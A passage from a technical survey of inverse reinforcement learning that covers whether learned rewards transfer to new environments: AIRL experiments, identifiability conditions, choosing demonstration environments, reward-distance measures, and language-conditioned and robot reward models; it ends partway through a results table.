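They then ran two harder tests in simulation. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, going around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they learned a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one. For comparison, they reused a policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a similar method that copies behaviour without recovering a reward, and trained another policy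 directly on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, re-optimised | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copied policy (GAIL) | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, an agent trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The ant trained on the state-only reward earned only about 41% of what it did with the true reward, although it learned to turn around and crawl forwards with its hind legs, a gait it had never used in the original training. The copied policy didn't move the ant forwards at all.

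The third row matters most for the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. In the maze, re-optimising the unrestricted reward did slightly worse than copying the policy, and on the ant it did only slightly better, so most of the advantage came from restricting the reward to states. But the restriction wasn't enough by itself. An earlier adversarial method, which judges whole runs instead of single steps, failed both tests with or without the restriction and had trouble learning even the original tasks.

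The restriction can also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, the unrestricted version of AIRL scored 1839.8, about as well as the expert, while the state-only version scored 891.9. The drop was much smaller on three other tasks. One possible reason is that the benchmark's own reward penalizes the force the agent uses, which the state may not include.

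### Trouble repeating the ant result

Later papers used the same two tests, with mixed results. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared a modified version of AIRL with the original and reported that the modified version's learned rewards brought the agent almost to the expert's score in all five trials of each test. *f-IRL* (2020) could not reproduce AIRL's published performance, so it compared its own method with the original ant figures. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an AIRL variant that reused old experience to learn faster solved the changed maze unreliably and couldn't relearn to walk on the changed ant.

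In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected that the learned reward failed because of the algorithm used to train the policy. Many later studies had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and rewards the agent for acting randomly. They instead learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, then used SAC to train a new policy in the changed environment.

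The tests covered three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one with disabled legs and one with longer legs. The combination came close to training on the true reward in all five cases, while rewards learned with SAC did poorly. This is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters. The length of training may matter too. The ant's reward was still changing after 4 million steps and took about 9 million to settle, so some earlier failures may have been due to stopping too soon.

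It is less clear why PPO helps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that a reward learned with SAC still depends partly on the training policy, and they attribute this to the bonus SAC gives for randomness. But their proof assumes that only the learner receives this bonus. In Fu, Luo and Levine's theory, the expert receives it too, and the dependence disappears. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the same combination for a different reason. They argue that learning from old experience makes the updates noisier, which makes the reward harder to recover.

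### Corrections to the theory

The proof of Theorem 5.1 has a gap when actions have random effects. The equation requires only that the expected value of d be the same for every action, but the proof concludes that d is the same in every state the robot could reach. Suppose a floor is so icy that the robot slides left or right with equal probability whatever it does. The tiles to its left and right are linked, but we can't tell from its choices which one it prefers. Cao and colleagues give a simpler counterexample, an environment with only one action. Every state may lead to every other, so all the states are linked, but watching an agent that has no choices reveals nothing about its reward. They write that the role of actions in the original condition is "not precisely stated".

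The corrected condition depends on whether the states can be given numbers, not all equal, so that in every state all actions lead to the same expected number. If they can, a learner could add a reward based on those numbers without changing the behaviour. If not, watching the expert determines a state-only reward up to a constant. Linked states are enough to determine the reward when each action has only one possible outcome, or when each state offers at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states. The maze and the ant have nearly predictable physics, so the correction probably doesn't affect those experiments, but it could matter for a robot that slips or drops things.

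Both 2024 papers propose another condition, which uses the matrix P of probabilities of moving between states when the expert is acting. After 1 is subtracted from each diagonal entry, the rank of the matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) should be one less than the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call this condition necessary and sufficient.

The test seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the reward, because the matrix P averages over the expert's actions and so hides what each action does. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example of an environment with three states that fails their test. The agent can never leave the first or third state, and from the middle one it moves to each of the three with probability ⅓. If the expert is choosing evenly among three actions that each lead reliably to a different state, then it is indifferent between the states,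 and Cao and colleagues' condition guarantees that the learner can recover the reward. If there is only one action and its result is random, the learner finds out nothing about the reward, even though P is the same. The test also wrongly passes many environments with only one action.

A related problem is that the proof assumes nearly what it was supposed to show. It sets the difference between the learned and true rewards to 0, then solves the equation to conclude that d is constant.

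Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also used random matrix theory to argue that large environments almost always pass their test. They modelled environments in which any state may lead directly to any other, apart from a limited number of obstacles. A real kitchen doesn't fit this model, because a robot can step only to neighbouring tiles. The practical advice about PPO and SAC is based on the experiments, so it doesn't depend on this argument.

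### Instructions about manner

Instructions can convey some information about the reward that behaviour leaves out. Someone who only minded the robot taking action b would be unlikely to say "get to G", which names a state. But many instructions describe how to do something, such as "carry it slowly" or "put it down gently". Theorem 5.1 may not apply to these, because it requires the true reward to depend only on states.

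Suppose a robot can either place a cup in the sink or drop it in, and its state records only where the cup is. Both actions lead to the same state, so a reward that depends only on the state (a state-only reward) must assign them equal value, which implies that the speaker will choose each half the time. If the speaker places the cup nine times out of ten, no state-only reward can explain that behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove a general test, a set of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward fits the behaviour exactly. A learner that ran the test could find out that it was wrong to assume a state-only reward. If the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the closest fit, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

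Requests that don't concern manner can also cause difficulty. The reward program for the errand with the cup and the rug also depends on the action, because it subtracts 0.1 points for a step and nothing for standing still.

The obvious remedy is to record more in the state. If the state includes the cup's speed, "carry it slowly" becomes a reward for states with low speed, and that reward should still work with a different floor or arm. But the designer has to think of including speed in advance, and a speaker may care about something the state leaves out, such as noise.

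Recording everything in the state brings back the original problem. Suppose the state includes the robot's last action. In the first example, the training data then contain "at G, having done a" and "at N, having done b". A state-only reward that gives the 1 for being at G fits these data perfectly, and so does one that gives it for having done a. After the swap, the robot reaches "at N, having done a" and "at G, having done b", which never occurred in training. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the training environment to link all the states. Someone therefore has to decide which details of the state can count towards the reward, because the person's behaviour in one environment can't settle that.

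## How many environments are needed to identify the reward?

Two environments can be enough to identify a person's reward up to a constant, if the learner observes the same person in both and the dynamics differ in the right way. One environment is never enough unless the learner restricts the rewards it considers, as the state-only version of AIRL does. In practice, the two environments also have to differ substantially, because demonstrations are finite and the inference can magnify small errors.

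### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose a person uses two buttons to move a robot between a kitchen and a hall. Button A keeps the robot where it is, and button B sends it to the other room. The person wants the robot in the kitchen, which is worth 1 point per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of room and button, so it is a point in four-dimensional space.

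Behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state unknown, so there are two unknowns here. One is the constant, which is harmless because this task never ends. The other is the multiple of a set of adjustments, one for each room and button, that can be added to the reward without changing what the person does. We can calculate these adjustments by giving the kitchen a value of 1 and the hall a value of 0. Each adjustment is then the current room's value minus 0.9 times the next room's value. For example, it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for pressing A in the kitchen and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for pressing B in the hall.

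| | Kitchen, A | Kitchen, B | Hall, A | Hall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetermined direction | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| True reward minus that direction | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Undetermined direction with the buttons swapped | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

The reward in the third row fits the person's behaviour perfectly, but it assigns value to the button presses that led to the kitchen instead of to being there. If the buttons are swapped and the robot presses them itself, re-optimising for this reward makes it leave the kitchen by pressing A and then press B in the hall forever. It collects 0.9 at every step, and the person gets nothing.

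If we ignore constants, the learner can infer from the first environment only that the reward lies on a line. Watching the same person use the swapped buttons gives a second line, in the direction shown in the last row. The true reward lies on both lines, which cross at only one point. With more states, each line becomes a space with more dimensions, but the learner can still identify the reward up to a constant if the two environments have no undetermined direction in common except the constant.

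### Conditions for identification

Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments "value-distinguishing". Formally, they consider the equation

v(s) − γ₁ × (expected v(s′) in environment 1) = w(s) − γ₂ × (expected w(s′) in environment 2)

for every state s and action a, where v and w are functions of the state. The pair is value-distinguishing if v or w has to be constant in every solution. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the failure in terms of shaping. Identification is impossible if one could shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same reward both times. Since there is an equation for every state and action but only two unknowns per state, the condition tends to hold when actions have varied effects.

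The two environments can even have the same dynamics if the people in them discount the future differently. Shaping trades reward now for reward later at a rate set by the discount factor γ, so a trade that leaves a patient person's behaviour unchanged would alter an impatient person's. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner can identify the reward this way under exactly the condition that would let it identify a state-only reward from one person.

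Rolland and colleagues also turned the general condition into a test that a computer can run. The test puts the undetermined directions of both environments side by side in one matrix and computes its rank. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one less than 2|S| because both environments share the constant. For the two rooms, the required rank is 3, and the matrix for the original and swapped buttons has that rank. All 100 random examples that they tried, with 18 states and 5 actions, also passed the test.

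Many realistic environments fail the test because they contain something the agent can't influence, such as the weather or a stock market. Suppose the state records whether the neighbours are playing music. A reward that adds a point whenever there is music fits the person's behaviour just as well as the true one, because the person can't affect the music. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of such environments can identify the reward, even if the pattern of music differs between them. The extra point is harmless until the robot reaches an environment where it can affect the music.

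The learner therefore doesn't always need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits a person's behavior in two environments leads to the best policy in a third if and only if watching the person in the third wouldn't narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid where a random wind pushes the agent one extra step. Demonstrations under four different wind patterns never identified the reward, but they were enough to train an optimal policy under a new pattern, and demonstrations under a fifth pattern added nothing.

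Restricting the reward to a few features also helps. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments identified it exactly.

### Environments that are barely different

The rank test is only pass/fail. Suppose the second environment is the same as the first except that button B fails 5% of the time in the kitchen. This pair passes the test, but its two lines meet at an angle of only about 1°, compared with 84° for the pair with original and swapped buttons.

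The angle matters because a finite number of demonstrations shows only that the reward is close to each line. If the reward is within 0.01 of both lines, the learner's estimate could be off by about 0.015 with the swapped buttons, but with the unreliable button it could be off by about 1.2, which is as large as the reward itself.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an extreme example in which actions barely affect where the agent goes. The learned reward is the exact negative of the true one, but both demonstrators appear nearly optimal under it and the environments pass the rank test. They propose measuring the principal angles between the two sets of undetermined directions, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is always 0 because both sets contain the constant, so they use the second, θ. If the demonstrators are within ε of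 optimal under the learned reward in both environments, the suboptimality in any new environment is at most

C × ε / sin²(θ/2)

where C depends on the problem but not on the angle. Dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies ε by about 2 for the swapped buttons and by about 13,600 for the unreliable one. The bound is better for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses, because C can be enormous. With the usual bonus for randomness, it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

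The idea was tested in a grid with two demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls.

Exact transfer isn't guaranteed with a single training environment, but they also show that the possible loss shrinks as the new dynamics approach the old ones, provided the rewards are bounded. So a single training environment should resemble the one where the robot will work, while two should be as different from each other as possible.

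### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are expensive, so it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that a learner free to design any environment needs only a small number of them to remove this kind of ambiguity. Villin and colleagues study a more practical case, in which the learner picks from a fixed list and asks for a new demonstration each time. Their method has four steps:

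1. Go through the list in rotation until the reward estimate is fairly reliable.
2. For each environment, calculate how much information a demonstration there would add in the directions that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the most to add.
4. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

"Information" here means how much the best policy would change if the reward moved slightly in a given direction. If the best policy wouldn't change at all, demonstrations in that environment can't show where the reward lies along that direction. In the two rooms, no number of demonstrations with the original buttons would show whether the person cares about the kitchen or about the buttons.

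After the first phase, the upper bound on worst-case suboptimality across the list falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions the environments can reveal together, not on how many environments are on the list. The bound for plain rotation gets worse as the list grows, because the learner keeps returning to environments that provide little new information.

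For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term. It measures how strongly the best policy there depends on directions that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this bias, and neither does choosing better among the same environments. The only remedy is a more varied list. (If the demonstrator also makes systematic mistakes, the bound grows in proportion to the reward that those mistakes cost.)

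### Learning from an unsolvable maze

One test used 100 mazes of 49 cells each. The agent could earn a reward by waiting in any of three goal cells. Active selection without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match rotation with 100. This version of active selection often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal.

A maze with unreachable goals can be informative. In an open layout of this kind, the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same. In a solvable maze, it would probably have headed for a goal and shown less about the cells along the way.

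This relies heavily on the noisy-rational model, in which a person with no reason to prefer any action over the others chooses each with equal probability. A real person whose goal is blocked might stand still or give up, and the learner could mistake this for a preference for that spot.

### Transfer to 1,000 unseen environments

Villin and colleagues also tested transfer with random environments of 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had a list of ten training environments and saw 100 demonstrations. The researchers then evaluated it in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst suboptimality. Every pair of environments in a "uniform" list differs by a similar amount, while an "arbitrary" list has some environments that are nearly redundant and others that are unlike the rest. The figures below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

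| Method | Uniform list | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a first phase of rotation | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rotation throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy copied from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With either list, the reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy. The learner could assign a separate reward to every combination of state and action, so one environment left much of the reward undetermined. Re-optimising for a new environment then maximises the arbitrary part of the reward along with the part the person intended. A copied policy also has problems in a new environment, but it isn't re-optimised for those arbitrary rewards.

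When the list was uniform, the variety of environments mattered more than the choice between learning a reward and copying a policy. A single policy copied from varied environments scored 4.91, far better than a reward learned in one environment. With the arbitrary list, variety alone helped little. Rotation scored 19.59, barely better than copying from a single environment, while active selection lowered the score to 12.63.

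The version that skips the first phase scored best, but the theory doesn't cover it. The two-phase version was close behind. The tests were also small enough that the researchers could list every state in a table and compute the best policies without approximation, and their simulated demonstrators behaved exactly as the learner assumed. It remains unclear whether active selection would save as many demonstrations with real people and robots.

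### Acting when several rewards still fit

A robot may have to act before anyone can show it a second environment, when more than one reward may still fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli divide its options into three groups. The robot can pick one of these rewards arbitrarily, choose the policy that loses least under the worst of them, or average over all of them.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops the worst-case approach and a way to measure how much the ambiguity reduces performance. Its algorithm handles the narrower problem of deciding which of two policies is better. When the robot has to choose among all policies, the worst-case approach can be overly cautious and hard to compute. It also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the worst case is infinitely bad.

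Averaging requires a prior over rewards. Treating all rewards within a fixed range as equally probable makes some policies more probable than others before the robot has seen anything. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct a prior that treats all policies equally. Under this prior, if the demonstrator always acts optimally, the average reward is, up to scale, 1 for each action the demonstrator took and 0 for the alternatives. If the demonstrator is noisy, the average is the imitation reward, which is the log-probability of each action.

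In the two rooms, this average gives 1 point for pressing A in the kitchen and 1 for pressing B in the hall. Apart from scale, this matches the third row of the table, so the robot would end up in the hall after the swap. The researchers saw the same pattern in a grid when they reversed the direction keys in the new environment. The robot largely repeated the demonstrator's key presses, even though those keys now moved it the opposite way.

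The calculation is correct, but it uses only the person's behaviour, which gives no reason to think that people care more about rooms than about buttons. A better prior would include the knowledge that they do, and a sentence such as "stay in the kitchen" could also supply it.

### Fixing the reward by convention

Another option is to resolve the ambiguity with an assumption. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer from one source environment to one target in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They set the average reward in each state in advance, for instance by fixing the reward for a "no treatment" action, and then ask how best to estimate everything else from limited data.

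Hao and colleagues learn the reward in the source environment and plan with it in the target environment by solving both problems together. The obvious method is to solve them one after the other, but the learned reward never fits the data perfectly, and planning then treats the leftover error as part of the reward. Solving them together largely cancels the effect of that error, though errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

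They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. With 2,500 source episodes, the joint method cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but the resulting decisions hardly improved, with suboptimality falling from 0.171 to 0.168. The joint method is therefore more useful for judging how well a treatment plan will work than for choosing one.

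These figures measure suboptimality against the reward that the convention picks out, so they don't show whether the convention was right. In the two rooms, one reasonable-sounding convention is that A is worth 0 because it does nothing. Under that convention, the only reward that fits the original buttons gives −9 for pressing B in the kitchen and +9 for pressing it in the hall. After the swap, the robot again leaves the kitchen and presses B in the hall forever. Better estimation would only make the learner more certain of this reward.

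### Comparing rewards without training policies

Testing a learned reward in every environment requires training a policy in each one, so researchers have looked for ways to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. A useful measure of the distance between the two rewards has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, such as those introduced by reward shaping.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed the best-known measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

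R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores shaping, added constants and positive scaling.

For the true reward in the two rooms, the adjusted value is +0.45 if the robot lands in the kitchen and −0.45 if it lands in the hall. For the reward that pays for button presses, it is +0.45 for the presses that used to lead to the kitchen and −0.45 for the others. The distance between them depends on the sample:

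| Transitions in the sample | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those possible with the original buttons | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination of room, button and next room | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those possible with the swapped buttons | −1 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits suboptimality even under new dynamics, but only if the sample covers the transitions the policies would make under those dynamics. The first row shows what can go wrong when it doesn't.

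Covering every combination creates a different problem, because many of the transitions are impossible in training and a learned reward may have meaningless values for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). DARD also ignores shaping and scale, but it uses a model of the dynamics to stay close to transitions that can happen. For learned rewards in simulated physical tasks, it predicted policy performance better than EPIC did. Its support is mainly experimental, and a small distance under one model of the dynamics offers little assurance under another. With the original buttons, the two rewards above have a DARD distance of 0.

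Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced a family of distances with a stronger guarantee in *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison, 2023). For a given environment, a STARC distance removes every difference between two rewards that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, including differences that average out over the possible next states. It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. This distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible totals. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that some policy that looks better than another under the learned reward is much worse under the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove similar two-sided bounds for agents with a bonus for randomness. Their distance removes shaping but keeps the scale, because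 a larger reward makes such an agent more consistent.

These two-sided guarantees apply to one environment at a time. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0 with the original buttons and as large as possible with the swapped buttons, where the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Like suboptimality, all these measures require knowing the true reward, so researchers can't use them on a reward inferred from a real speaker.

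## Do rewards learned from language transfer better than policies?

Rewards learned from language have transferred better than copied policies when the agent could plan exactly for the reward or practise with enough guidance, but not when it had to find the goal by trial and error. Fu and colleagues found both results in the same simulated houses.

### Learning to score what the agent sees

Their method, language-conditioned reward learning, trains a neural network to compute a reward from a command and a view of the surroundings. The commands follow a fixed grammar, either "go to X" or "move X to Y", and each comes with ten demonstrations of the best behaviour. The view consists of four small images, one for each compass direction, in which the simulator has already labelled what every pixel shows. The agent can step forward, turn left or right, or pick up and put down an object.

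Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a training task and use the network to score every position in that house under the command.
2. Compute the best policy for those scores exactly, using the known dynamics of the house.
3. Compare how often this policy and the demonstrations visit each position.
4. Adjust the network to raise the reward where the demonstrations go more often than the policy, and to lower it where the policy goes more often.

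For example, if the network wrongly rewards being near a sofa, the policy will linger there while the demonstrations go straight past, so the next update lowers the reward near sofas.

The reward depends on what the agent sees rather than on its coordinates, so the same network can compute rewards in a house with a different floor plan. The agent then learns a new policy to maximise them. Training the reward network requires knowing the environment's dynamics, but using it doesn't, because the agent can learn by trial and error in a house that nobody has mapped.

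### Results in new houses

The experiment had 1,413 tasks, 76 house layouts and 14 objects. Fu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 tasks with new combinations of objects and places in the same houses, and on 173 tasks in new houses. For comparison, they trained a policy network of nearly the same design to reproduce the best actions directly. They also trained a reward network on the true reward to show how well such a network can perform.

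| What the agent used | Training tasks | New tasks, known houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Learned reward, exact planner | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward fitted to the true one, exact planner | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The learned reward did better than the cloned policy in every test. In new houses, it kept 54% of its training score, while the policy kept 21%. Training on many houses probably helped, since a reward learned from a single environment can transfer worse than copied behaviour.

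But the comparison favours the reward, because the planner had the whole layout of the new house and a score for every position in it, while the policy had no memory and only the view from its current position. In an unfamiliar hallway, that view may not show which way the bathroom is, so even a policy that interpreted the command perfectly could still go the wrong way. The policy also did badly on its training tasks, so its poor results are not entirely due to poor transfer.

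The learned rewards often gave credit for arriving with the object still in hand, perhaps because of the demonstrations. When the command is "move the cup to the bathroom", the agent is in the bathroom just before it lets go of the cup, so a reward for being there probably fits the demonstrations almost as well as a reward for delivery. Fu and colleagues think this error explains why the agent did worse at moving objects than at going to places. Their results support this only partly, because success on moving tasks was 6 to 7 points lower than on going tasks in training and in new houses, but 9 points higher for new tasks in known houses.

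### When the agent has to find the goal itself

The exact planner needs the dynamics of the new house. Fu and colleagues also tried a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent that learns from its own attempts. Success rates in new houses were as follows.

| Reward | Exact planner | DQN | DQN with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations | 36.4% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| Fitted to the true one | 65.7% | 9.2% | 57.5% |

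With DQN alone, the learned reward did no better than the cloned policy. The reward fitted to the true reward barely did better, so the main obstacle was finding the goal. If only one sequence of 20 actions reaches the goal, an agent that picks among four actions at random will find it about once in a trillion attempts.

The shaping term guides the agent towards the goal at every step, but computing it requires the dynamics, which a robot in an unmapped house wouldn't have. With shaping, the fitted reward reached 57.5% but the learned reward reached only 14.9%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward contains many small errors, which can trap a learner even though they matter little to a planner.

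Suppose the learned reward gives 10 points at the goal and, by mistake, 0.05 points per step beside a sofa. In 30 steps, the agent can earn at most 1.5 points by the sofa, so a planner ignores the sofa and heads for the goal. The best route is the same with or without the mistake, so training on demonstrations does little to correct it. But a learner that has never reached the goal can earn up to 1.5 points by the sofa and has found no reward elsewhere. It learns to stay by the sofa, which makes it even less likely to find the goal.

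DQN with shaping did just as badly in the training houses, at 12.9%, so its poor performance in new houses isn't a failure of transfer. The results with the exact planner show that the reward still captured much of the command's meaning in new houses.

### Adversarial versions

Adversarial methods such as AIRL can learn a reward without knowing the dynamics. AGILE, another adversarial method, trains a classifier to recognise states that fulfil a command and uses the classifier's output as the reward. In the house environments used by Fu and colleagues, AGILE never completed a task that involved moving an object, and its overall success rate in new houses was 15.1%.

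They also ran a version of GAIL that used the discriminator's output as the reward and planned exactly for it. This reward and the IRL reward both scored 66.9% in training, but in new houses the GAIL reward scored 28.3% and the IRL reward 36.4%. This comparison is fairer than the one with the cloned policy because both agents planned exactly and had the same training score. The difference is only 8 points on 173 tasks, but it fits the theory behind AIRL.

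In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2021) moved from fixed grammars to human-written instructions. They used Room-2-Room, a dataset of 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings, with three instructions per route averaging 29 words each. They extended AIRL to take instructions, trained it in 61 buildings, and tested it in those and in 11 new ones. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal.

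| Method | Known buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' method without exact planning | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| AGILE | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| Zhou and Small's method | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| The same method after practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

In the first four rows, the agent learned a policy in the old buildings and used it unchanged in the new ones. Any learned reward was used only to train that policy, so these rows don't show whether the reward itself transfers.

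Only the last row involves further training in the new buildings. The agent moved through them without instructions, and a second network, the goal generator, wrote an instruction for each route it had taken. The agent then treated these routes and instructions as expert demonstrations and updated both its policy and its reward. The 13-point improvement required no human instructions or demonstrations from the new buildings. But because the reward changed during this training, and the main comparison doesn't include a copied policy given the same further training, we can't tell how much the original reward contributed.

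The goal generator also helped in the original training by giving the reward more varied instructions to learn from. Zhou and Small first used it to describe the agent's own routes, and gave the discriminator each route and its description as a correct example. Success in known buildings fell from 44.9% to 42.7%. The generated instructions appeared only in correct examples, so the discriminator learned to classify them as correct whatever the agent did. When the researchers also generated instructions for the expert routes, similar wording appeared in the incorrect examples too, and success rose to 50.4%.

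### Changing the task with a sentence

A speaker can also demonstrate one task and say how the next one differs. In *Zero-shot Task Adaptation using Natural Language* (Goyal, Mooney and Niekum, 2021), the learner sees someone rearrange objects on three shelves and reads a correction such as "move the green flat block from bottom left to top left". Other corrections add a step, leave one out or swap the final positions of two objects. The learner needs both the demonstration and the sentence to identify the new goal.

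The system, LARVA, predicts an image of the final arrangement and scores each state by how closely it matches that image. It completed more than 95% of the new tasks when the sentences followed a template and more than 70% when people wrote them freely.

LARVA can learn to predict either a state's reward or its value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. An agent with accurate values can act without further training, but values depend on the environment's dynamics. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest predicting rewards when the dynamics are complicated, although the agent must then learn a policy separately.

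*Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning* (Goyal, Mooney and Niekum, 2023) compared adapting the reward with adapting the policy. Reward adaptation predicts the new goal, rewards the agent for getting closer to it and lets the agent practise. Policy adaptation translates the action that would suit the old task into one for the new task, with no practice. One task was to move two pieces of furniture on a small grid, and the other was to walk to a point in a room. The test sentences named furniture in combinations that hadn't appeared in training.

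With sentences written by people, the reward version achieved 68% as many successes during practice in the furniture task as an agent that knew the true goal, and 74% as many in the walking task. The policy version completed 15.3% of its furniture attempts and 3.9% of its walking attempts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the reward version's are relative to another agent's successes during practice, while the policy version's are plain success rates.

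Most of the reward version's shortfall came from predicting the wrong goal. When the researchers supplied the true goal and kept the learned measure of distance, the reward version did about as well as the benchmark. It also came close with template sentences, at 87% and 94%. Interpreting the language was therefore a larger problem here than re-optimisation, unlike in Fu and colleagues' house experiments. The reward here guides the agent at every step, so the agent doesn't have to find the goal by chance.

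Combining the two versions worked best. An agent that started from the adapted policy and practised on the adapted reward succeeded 93% more often than the benchmark in the furniture task and 28% more often in the walking task. It could beat an agent that knew the true goal because that agent started from a random policy.

### Robot reward models since 2025

In newer systems, a reward model takes an instruction and a video of the robot and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. Reward programs usually need the exact positions of objects, but these models need only camera images.

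*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on 20 simulated tasks with five demonstrations each, plus about 356,000 recordings from other robots. All the recordings showed successful attempts, so the researchers created failures by playing parts of them backwards. A reversed video of a robot grasping a cup looks like the robot dropping it, and the model learns to lower its estimate. The researchers also trained a policy on the demonstrations. The policy could then practise a new task using only an instruction and the model's rewards.

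On eight new tasks, the robot succeeded 79% of the time after 100,000 steps of practice. These tasks looked similar to the training tasks but needed different movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it. With the best rival reward model, the robot succeeded about 40% of the time. The pre-trained policy alone almost never succeeded, and neither did a policy that practised with only a bonus for success, which shows that the robot needed the learned reward as well as practice. However, the researchers chose tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably.

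On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success from 12% to 68% across five tasks. Three of the tasks involved something new, such as clutter, a different spatial arrangement or the request to "put the fruit-colored object in the box". A person had to reset the scene after each attempt and tell the robot when it had succeeded.

The *ReWiND* model was trained with demonstrations from the environment where it was used. When the researchers left these out, the model could still track progress in successful videos, but it could no longer reliably rank failures below successes. The correlation between its ranking and the correct one fell from 0.82 to 0.18. The main results are therefore better evidence of transfer to new tasks than to new environments.

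*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied scenes. The researchers had 22 models rate 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). The videos covered 14 types of robot and task descriptions absent from the training data of the researchers' own model. That model had the smallest average error, 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. The general-purpose models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

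Errors varied widely between scenes and robots. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 points on one set of recordings to 1.37 on another, and Lee and colleagues' own model was off by 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still give a particular robot inaccurate rewards.

Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to train a real arm on two tasks in settings that weren't in the reward model's training data. Each result below comes from 20 trials.

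| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
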